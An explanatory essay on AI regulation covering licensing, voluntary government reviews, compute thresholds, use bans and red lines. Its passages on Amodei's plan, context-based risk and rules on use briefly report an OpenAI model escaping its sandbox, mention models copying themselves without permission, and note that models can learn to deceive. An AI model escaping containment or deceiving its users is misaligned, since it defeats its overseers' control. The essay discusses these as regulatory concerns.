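Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a license would work even if regulators knew what to test for. In 2023 they published *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* in their newsletter, now called *AI as Normal Technology*, like their essay. They called the policy nonproliferation, a term from nuclear weapons policy, because it tries to limit how many people have a technology.

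Reliability critics think malicious developers would not apply for a license. A government could watch data centers for large training runs, but as training gets cheaper, it would have to watch smaller and smaller customers. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $2.3 million seven years later.

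Narayanan and Kapoor's example from 2023 was Falcon, then one of the best open language models. Its training took 384 chips and 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. They put the cost at under $1 million. That is correct at the lowest rental price they give, which makes the total about $800,000, but at the highest price it would have been about $2.3 million. A great many organizations could afford either sum.

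OpenAI and others had suggested licensing only models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Narayanan and Kapoor called this "perhaps" more feasible, but they still expected enforcement to require extraordinary government powers and the policy to gain a few years at most.

Their other complaint is that a license would protect the companies that already lead. This worries reliability critics in particular because a model's flaws do more harm when more people rely on it. If thousands of apps run on one company's model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, someone it wrongly rejects may be unable to get a job anywhere, whereas different models would at least make different mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor also saw the AI companies' lobbying for licenses as an attempt at regulatory capture.

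A supporter of licensing could reply that these complaints can't both be fully true, because a license would protect big companies from start-ups only if the government could enforce it.

Both complaints can be partly true, however, because they are about different people. A start-up with investors, an office and American customers will obey the law, so a licensing requirement could keep it from competing. The same requirement could fail to stop the people it was meant for, such as a foreign intelligence service, because they will not obey it.

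How likely that is depends on how many organizations can build a frontier model. If only five can, and all of them want to sell in the United States, a license binds everyone who matters and adds little to the concentration that the cost of training has already produced. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation may even need an industry of a few large companies, and they note that data center operators could spot the largest training runs. If a hundred organizations in twenty countries can build the model, the license will miss many of them and burden mostly the small, law-abiding ones. As training gets cheaper, more organizations can reach any given level of capability, so the license can delay the spread of a dangerous capability but probably can't prevent it.

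The delay may be short. By May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan thought the most capable models were at most a few months ahead of what was publicly available. Kahn reported in July that the Chinese company Moonshot had nearly matched the best American models much sooner than many people expected. A few months would still be useful, but mainly if hospitals and power companies used them to repair their software, as Kapoor and Narayanan would like.

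### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Kapoor and Narayanan broadened their argument in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people because of anticipated harm, burdens companies that aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal government processes, for instance through an emergency declaration. They don't rule out such interventions, but they demand a stronger justification the more of these features an intervention has.

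Much of Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence comes from encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them. The US government feared that criminals would use it, so it put export controls on encryption software, proposed a way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast this with nuclear weapons, where controls were very costly but somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They think AI has no equivalent bottleneck. Advanced chips may come closest, and the two regard American limits on chip exports as a modest intervention, though not one that will keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

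Their definition helps separate proposals that sound alike. A licensing requirement that Congress enacted after hearings would restrict developers because of anticipated harm, but it would not bypass the normal process. The objection about responsibility is much weaker against rules on loss of control than against rules on misuse. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the developer is only indirectly involved. If a model escapes its developer's control, there is no criminal, and the developer is the obvious party to hold responsible.

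Kapoor and Narayanan also ask supporters where they would stop, for example whether they would require approval for every new model or restrict researchers' travel. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that each new capability will prompt a demand for more power. They rate voluntary testing before release fairly low on their scale and think it could give defenders time to prepare. The White House was about to try it when they wrote.

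### A voluntary review, and then a freeze

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company let only selected organizations use it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives to discuss it, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported Kevin Hassett's May 6 comparison with an FDA drug as part of a plan to vet new models like Mythos.

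Fortune (2026) reported the same day that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

The order that followed was much milder than Hassett's remark. The White House planned to hold a signing ceremony on May 21 but postponed it over concerns about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Trump signed the order privately on June 2. It invites developers to submit their most advanced models for a security review before release and gives the government 30 days to complete it, down from a proposed 90. The National Security Agency runs classified benchmarks for the review, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The order expressly states that it does not authorize licensing, preclearance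 or permitting requirements, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios reported on the essay in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (June 10, 2026).

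The disclaimer in the order did little to protect his company later that month. The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally limit what companies may send abroad, to freeze Mythos overnight, along with Fable, a model of the same class that Anthropic had just released to the public. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established rules, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. To avoid a similar freeze, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model to everyone in early July, after more negotiation and testing with the Commerce Department.

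This episode was far more extraordinary, by Kapoor and Narayanan's definition, than a license would have been. Officials acted on anticipated harm, restricted the developer and its customers instead of any attacker, and improvised the procedure. The episode also supports the Cato Institute's suspicion that White House reviews amount to approval in practice, because a developer that has seen the government freeze a competitor's model will probably feel obliged to submit its own when invited.

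### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the freeze "a bit of a wake-up call". On July 14 he published a plan for a standards body modeled on FINRA, the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it.

The leading AI companies would likewise pay for Hassabis's body, and most of its board would be independent. At first, developers would voluntarily share their frontier models with the body up to 30 days before release, and it would test them for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deception. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", passing them could become a requirement for deployment in the United States. The rules would cover every frontier model, including foreign models and those that anyone can download.

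Marcus was delighted, and in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI* he called the FINRA model "excellent". But he thinks the tests should be mandatory, transparent, independent and broad, and he judged that the White House's version fell short on all four. He was especially pleased that Hassabis wanted independent technical experts, because AI companies have an obvious interest in the results and the government was considering buying stakes in them.

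Marcus originally proposed, though, that the regulator weigh a system's benefits against its risks, as the FDA does with a drug. Hassabis's plan includes the review before release that Marcus called for, but tests for hacking and deception won't show whether a chatbot gives good medical advice, so the plan leaves out much of what reliability critics worry about.

Bengio, from the catastrophic-risk side, asked for some of the same things as Marcus. He told Fortune that he understood the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a precise roadmap to mandatory ones, along with independent audits. Even David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who generally opposes tech regulation, preferred a body of this kind to direct government regulation. Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering one under the Securities and Exchange Commission.

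FINRA's record is not encouraging. In its first year with the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labeled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities lawsuits, found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. A former head of enforcement at FINRA has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. An AI body that depended on a handful of companies for its budget might be even more lenient.

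Chris Fall resigned in July after about three months as head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the government. The administration had replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. People who know how to test frontier models have often worked for the companies that make them, so a regulator that refuses to hire their former employees may struggle to find qualified testers.

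Kahn adds that rules for the American market can't reach a model that a foreign government builds for its own military.

### Amodei's plan and the White House accord

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial competition could make AI more dangerous. But Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

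The White House chose a voluntary agreement. On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

On November 30, Amodei proposed binding rules. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and he rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants legislation built on five principles, which Stanton describes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

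Developers would have to report serious incidents and assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test every frontier model. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. A speed limit would stop AI from improving itself without human involvement, and another rule would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

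Amodei's plan gives the government more control than Hassabis's. Officials could block a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from selling it, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. That would cover cases like the OpenAI model that got out of its sandbox. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, also includes emergency powers to suspend models. Amodei would make officials follow a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. His company had faced something close to such a decision in June. This safeguard would meet Kapoor and Narayanan's objection about bypassing normal government, but his plan would still restrict developers because of anticipated harm.

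For the speed limit, Amodei suggests a waiting period before developers can use a much stronger model to help build the next one. He proposes 60 to 90 days in law, according to Reuters, as relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The gap between 14 days and 60 suggests a limit to what a company will give up while its competitors are free to carry on. Amodei says self-regulation is not a complete solution because a single company that doesn't follow the others could endanger the public.

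Any such law would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto whatever Congress passed.

On December 3, the administration's AI task force and the six companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By December 31, each company is to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies face no penalty for missing a deadline, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, and the auditors will work for the companies whose models they check.

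## What sets off regulation: training compute or the use of the system

Hassabis's tests and Amodei's rules would apply only to frontier models, so somebody has to decide which models those are. Lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model. It is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. Many reliability critics would rather regulate a system according to what people use it for. The two approaches cover almost entirely different products.

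### Counting the operations

A language model consists of parameters, numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens needs roughly this much compute:

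*C* = 6*ND*

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came out in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so *N* is 37 billion for this purpose. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

*C* = 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) gives nearly the same figure for DeepSeek-V3, 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and describes the model as close to the state of the art in August 2025. Laws on powerful models apply from either 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) or 10^26. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of the lower amount and a thirtieth of the higher one. To reach 10^26 with a model of the same size, DeepSeek would have had to train it on about 450 trillion tokens.

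Scher and colleagues also estimate that 16 H100s, which are widely used Nvidia AI chips, would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations. At that rate, 16,000 H100s would take ten weeks to perform 10^26.

Software that scores patients or benefit claimants is far below this scale. Suppose a company trains a small neural network, with one million parameters, on ten million patient records to predict which patients will get sicker, and goes through the records 100 times. If each record counts as one token, the network trains on a billion tokens.

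*C* = 6 × 10^6 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^15 FLOP

That is less than a billionth of 10^25, and a single H100 would finish the training in about six seconds. The figures are invented, but they are on the high side, since many tools of this kind are simpler than a neural network. No compute threshold in law would have covered Epic's sepsis tool or Michigan's fraud detection algorithm. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because one low enough to cover them would also cover models that students train for homework.

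### The lines in law

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set the American pattern for compute thresholds. It required reports on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and on DNA or RNA models trained with more than 10^23, as the policy writer Dean Ball described in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state law still uses the 10^26 threshold.

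California enacted SB 53 that September. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which contains the law's text, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) or other modification by the developer. Every developer of such a model has some duties, such as reporting serious incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before count as "large" and have additional duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

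New York's RAISE Act originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the compute had cost more than $100 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also defined a large developer by total spending on compute. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill lacked "adequate specificity" and had agreed on changes with the legislature by the time she signed it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the March 2026 amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. Illinois adopted the same compute and revenue thresholds in July, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate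 Frontier AI* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act in Congress would keep the training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations but divide developers into more tiers. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Trahan's office, lists two higher tiers based on revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months.

| Law or bill | Status | Training compute | Company size that adds duties |
|---|---|---|---|
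| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 FLOP | None, but regulators may consider other criteria, such as a model's number of users |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Begins January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million |
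| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | 10^26 | Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending. Very large: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending |

The size tests can miss the unusual laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing. It would not count as large under the state laws. The FRONTIER Act's lower revenue threshold would cover most such laboratories once they had a product, but one that earned less than $50 million would stay in the bottom tier however much it spent.

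Supporters of an international treaty want to forbid training runs above a compute ceiling, whereas the state laws require companies above a threshold to publish documents. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four treaty proposals. One sets the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25, and two at 10^27. The two with the highest ceiling would also require a license for training runs from 10^25 FLOP upward.

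Scher and colleagues propose the lowest ceiling, 10^24 FLOP, and DeepSeek-V3 was already trained with three times that much. They would also monitor training runs from 10^22 FLOP, which a small start-up could manage, and ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model. By their count, 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are open-weight, so governments couldn't stop people from running them, but Scher and colleagues think governments could prevent large modifications. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP as part of a "Compute Pause Button", which governments would build from licenses, export controls and restrictions on the chips themselves.

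The four ceilings differ by a factor of 1,000, so even people who agree on a ban evidently disagree widely about where the danger starts.

### Europe's two tracks

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, bases some rules on training compute and others on how a system is used. The use-based rules ban a few uses and class others as high-risk, including hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and decisions about public benefits. Companies that sell high-risk systems have to manage the systems' risks and document how the systems work. These rules apply regardless of training compute, so even a small network that scores patients or claimants can be high-risk.

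The other set of rules applies to general-purpose models. The Act treats a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer shows otherwise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing those risks and reporting serious incidents. If a company built a hiring tool on a very large model, both sets of rules would apply, with the model's developer responsible for the model and the toolmaker for the tool.

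In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable for its AI rules. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, according to the National Law Review. Those for AI inside products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Two new bans on certain sexual images took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator's page *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

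The delay therefore affects the part of the Act that matters most to reliability critics. The Act will give a hospital buying a sepsis tool in 2027 less protection than originally intended, while the compute threshold is already in force. The same amendments gave the AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models, a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

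### Why count compute at all

A law aimed at dangerous models would ideally cover them based on what they can do. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accepts this but points out that people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. The developer plans its compute budget in advance, so a regulator can know before training starts that a model will exceed a compute threshold.

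Performance also improves fairly regularly with compute. As developers add compute, data and parameters, a model's errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Particular abilities improve less regularly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of arithmetic in the models that led to GPT-3, where scores stayed close to zero until around 2 × 10^22 FLOP and then jumped. For a supporter of thresholds, such jumps are a reason to examine every very large model, since nobody can be sure in advance what it will be able to do.

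A training-compute threshold exempts most small organizations because reaching it costs too much. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, and expected the largest training runs to cost billions of dollars soon. Universities and most start-ups can't afford to train a model near the threshold, and organizations that do cross it have enough money to hire lawyers.

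California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of experts to advise the state on such questions. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) compare possible triggers by when a developer can know the figure, how easily anyone can measure it and whether outsiders can check it. The number of users does poorly on the first test because nobody knows it until after release. An earlier AI law in New York shows why outside checks matter, since it let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them and many decided that it didn't.

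Compute should do well on that point too, since data center owners can see how heavily their chips are being used. But Ansari finds that the American, British and European schemes have all relied on developers to report their own figures, with no independent way to verify them. New York's problem therefore remains unsolved for now, although a large training run is much harder to hide than a hiring tool.

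Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute should not be the only trigger and may work best as an easy first filter for picking out models to examine more closely. Their group included people from both sides of the wider debate. Raji helped write the report, and Bengio and Narayanan reviewed a draft.

### What the number misses

Narayanan and Kapoor object to both the idea behind a compute threshold and the number chosen. In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, they complained that policymakers had no meaningful basis for choosing a threshold and had settled on 10^26 "rather arbitrarily". They argue that a model's safety depends largely on where and how people use it.

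Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link. The email reads like an ordinary message about a work deadline. The harm is in the linked web page, which the model is never shown, so a developer would have to stop its model from writing emails at all to keep it from writing phishing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead rely on email scanners and lists of dangerous sites. They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons.

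The argument is persuasive for harms that come from ordinary abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it applies less strongly to accidents. It fits poorly with the unreleased OpenAI model that broke out of its sandbox, since nobody was misusing it, although the weak sandbox and the conflicting instructions were part of the context. They also exclude overreliance on a model's legal or medical advice from the argument, which is one of the reliability critics' central worries, and grant that studying the model itself makes sense there.

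How much the argument counts against a threshold depends on what the threshold does. A treaty that bans training above 10^24 FLOP treats any model trained with more compute than that as dangerous. SB 53 uses compute only to decide which developers have to look for danger, and a rough measure may be good enough for that. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, agree that no research singles out 10^26 FLOP as the point where models become dangerous. But they add that the law routinely uses such proxies, and that most supporters of the number in California wanted it to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

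Training compute is a useful stand-in for risk only as long as it tracks risk. Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, questions whether it does in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). According to Ansari's summary in *Beyond Training* (2026), she argues that more compute does not reliably mean more risk and that the relationship between the two keeps changing.

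A fixed compute threshold can exclude increasingly capable models as developers find ways to train with less compute. According to estimates in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, better algorithms improve performance as much every nine months as doubling compute would. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls to a tenth after about 3.3 doublings, or 30 months. A capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would then take 10^25, and new models trained at that level would fall below the threshold in American law.

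Chips also get cheaper, which causes the opposite problem, because more and more ordinary companies can afford to cross a fixed compute threshold. Ball argued in 2024 that raising the threshold to keep up would leave only the biggest companies regulated, while smaller ones would soon match their models. He also contrasted AI with banking, where many rules depend on a bank's size. Banks want to grow, but AI companies already want to use less compute because it is a cost, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

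Lawmakers have made some provision for compute thresholds becoming outdated. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes to its definitions every year from 2027, though only the legislature can make them. The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise its thresholds by regulation, according to Rep. Trahan's office, whose summary mentions no power to lower them. Raising the thresholds would help when cheaper chips let more developers reach them, but not when more efficient training lets capable models stay below them.

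Distillation is a quicker way to stay below the compute threshold. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability. If the small model has 10 billion parameters and is trained on 10 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold. New York's original law addressed this by also covering models distilled from frontier models if the compute cost more than $5 million. The amended definition is practically identical to California's, according to Latham & Watkins, and California's has no such clause.

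Compute spent after training is an even bigger gap. Producing one token takes about 2*N* operations, or 74 billion for DeepSeek-V3, because the model predicts without adjusting its parameters. A 500-token answer takes about 3.7 × 10^13 operations, and a model that reasons for 50,000 tokens before answering uses 100 times as many. The extra reasoning can let it solve much harder problems, but none of that compute counts toward any threshold in the table.

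In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan are nearly certain that the much smaller o1-mini would have fallen below the training-compute threshold in California's earlier bill, SB 1047, even though it outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming. They also ask whether a hundred small models working together are less dangerous than one large model.

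Even the definition of training compute is disputed. Estimates often count only the final run of basic training on general text, while the EU also counts fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what to do about a run that crashes and starts again, or a model that goes on learning after release. If a frontier model invents a more efficient design and its developer uses that design to train a new model with little compute, should the law cover the new model? Legislators could answer any of these questions, but each state might answer differently, and the answers would have large financial consequences for a developer just below the compute threshold.

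### Other ways to draw the line

Regulating uses avoids counting training compute but can apply very broadly. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have made many businesses write an impact assessment for any AI system that had a material effect on someone's access to a job, a loan or medical care. The bill's definition of a decision also included smaller choices made along the way. In their reading, a company that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

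A court might have read the bill more sensibly, and a law that covered only the final decision about a person would avoid most of the problem. Their other complaint is harder to address. If a model has learned in training to deceive people, the business using it can't detect that and may itself be deceived. Rules on use are therefore a poor way to prevent loss of control, though they suit problems such as bad hospital software, which compute thresholds handle poorly.

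Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead. In their sample wording, the law would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion in a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They compare this with finance, where the rules for a bank depend partly on its size because its products change too fast for a regulator to examine one by one.

Several of the dangers they have in mind aren't tied to any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, hire an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee responsible for preventing such things. Regulating the company would also avoid the question of when an updated model becomes a new one, because the company would report at regular intervals on whatever it was training or running.

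A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but courts already know how to treat linked companies as one, and this would be easy to spot with only five to ten American firms at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about small developers. If dangerous abilities become cheap, many of the people who have them will spend far less than $1 billion, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this.

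Bommasani and colleagues raise a similar doubt about triggers based on a company's general size. DeepSeek was small when it built an influential model, while a huge company in another industry might only be trying AI out. A trigger that counts only AI spending, like those of Ball and Ramakrishnan and the FRONTIER Act, would exclude the huge company but could still miss another small developer like DeepSeek. California's legislators acknowledged this gap in SB 53, writing that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

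Regulating companies would do little to address reliability critics' concerns. Ball and Ramakrishnan explicitly exclude narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims, and a firm that sells risk scores to hospitals is unlikely to spend $1 billion on general-purpose AI.

A law could also impose duties based on tested capabilities, for example when a model can carry out a serious cyberattack, however much compute went into it. This trigger fits concerns about misuse much better than compute does, and Bommasani and colleagues call it promising, provided people can agree on which tests to trust. But test results come late, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings it under regulation. Using compute or spending to decide who must run the tests avoids this problem. SB 53 works roughly this way, requiring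 large developers to publish the capability thresholds they use but letting them choose those thresholds.

Lawmakers could instead use a general measure of ability, such as perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

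(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, the same as guessing uniformly among eight tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. Because perplexity measures the result of training rather than the compute used, it would reflect improvements from more efficient algorithms that a compute threshold would miss. But a regulator could measure it only once training was under way.

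Perplexity would still be only a rough guide to danger. A model's predictions can improve steadily while particular abilities appear suddenly, as arithmetic did in the models that led to GPT-3. Companies could also game the measure, for instance by training a model to predict the test passages badly without making it any worse at programming.

A limit on perplexity might push companies toward reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed. This training can make a model far better at writing software without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI used this method to train o1.

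## Bans on uses and red lines on capabilities

A compute threshold mostly decides which developers have extra duties. Lawmakers can also forbid some things outright, through use bans and red lines. A use ban prohibits people from using AI for a given purpose, whichever model they choose. A red line prohibits any AI system from having a certain ability or behaving in a certain way, whatever its purpose.

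Bans on uses and red lines on capabilities need different evidence. If a regulator suspects that a call center uses software to judge from workers' voices whether they are angry, which the EU forbids, it has to show what the software was for, but not how the model works or whether it works at all. The seller's brochure or the manager's dashboard would probably be enough.

Suppose a red line forbids models that can attack a power grid without human help. The regulator has to show that a model could do it, even if nobody has tried. If the red line instead forbids a behavior, such as a model copying itself to another computer without permission, the regulator needs records of it happening.

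### The EU's ten prohibitions

Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids certain AI practices. The first eight prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 added two more that took effect this December. Violations can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual revenue, according to *Chapter II*, a page from an independent guide to the Act.

| Forbidden practice | Main limits |
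|---|---|
| Manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques | Must distort their decisions and cause significant harm, or be likely to |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | Same harm requirement |
| Social scoring | Must lead to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated context |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Covers predictions based solely on profiling or personality |
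| Collecting face images indiscriminately for recognition databases | Covers images from the internet or security cameras |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses are legal |
| Using biometric data, such as faces, to infer race, politics, religion or sexuality | Some sorting of data is legal, including by police |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Three exceptions |
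| Making realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent | Cartoons and medical images are legal |
| Making child sexual abuse material | Police work and safety testing can be legal |

Most of these prohibitions depend on what a system is for, but the ban on manipulation also covers a system's effects, so a company can break it without meaning to. Proving a violation based on effects is much harder than finding a system's purpose in its marketing material, because a regulator would have to show that the system used a deceptive technique, that people made a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that significant harm resulted or was likely.

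The two new bans come closer to red lines. A company may not sell an image generator designed to undress people, or a general one that lacks adequate safeguards if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it. A regulator could check this by trying the product. But companies may still develop the underlying ability, which a strict red line would forbid. A deployer breaks the law only if it uses the system to make such images on purpose.

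EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the new bans through the wrong process when the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of bans. It also points out that European companies can still export systems that are illegal at home.

### When police may scan a crowd

The ban on live face recognition has so many exceptions that it works more like a permit system. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of kidnapping or trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

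Suppose police think a kidnapper has taken a child to a train station. Before scanning the crowd, they would have to assess how doing so would affect people's rights and register the scanning system in an EU database. A judge or independent authority would then have to approve the search and limit where and how long it could run. In an emergency, the police could start at once and ask for approval within 24 hours. If the request were refused, they would have to stop immediately and delete everything they had collected.

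Police also can't rely solely on a match to make a decision that harms someone. This is a reliability safeguard, because even a small error rate produces many false matches when cameras scan every traveler. The limits on time and place instead address the worry that accurate face recognition would let the state follow anyone anywhere.

National governments can be stricter than the EU, and police can use the exceptions only if their country's law allows it. The prohibition covers only live identification by police, so it doesn't apply to searching recorded footage the next day, though other rules in the Act may.

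### Therapy without a therapist

American states have banned AI therapy, which the EU allows. In Illinois, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of 2025 forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI to schedule appointments or prepare notes, but if they record a session, they need the client's written consent to use AI for the notes. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, talk to clients as a therapist would, or write treatment plans that they haven't reviewed and approved. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

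Nevada adopted a similar law the same year. It bars mental health professionals from using AI to provide care directly to patients, according to Orrick. Quartz (2026) reports that the law sets fines of up to $15,000 and that school counselors can't give an AI system a student's words and ask whether the student is in crisis.

Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont followed, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). Tennessee's ban is among the narrowest because it covers only systems that advertise or present themselves as qualified mental health professionals. Utah regulates AI therapy without banning it, and requires chatbots to protect users' health information and disclose that they aren't human.

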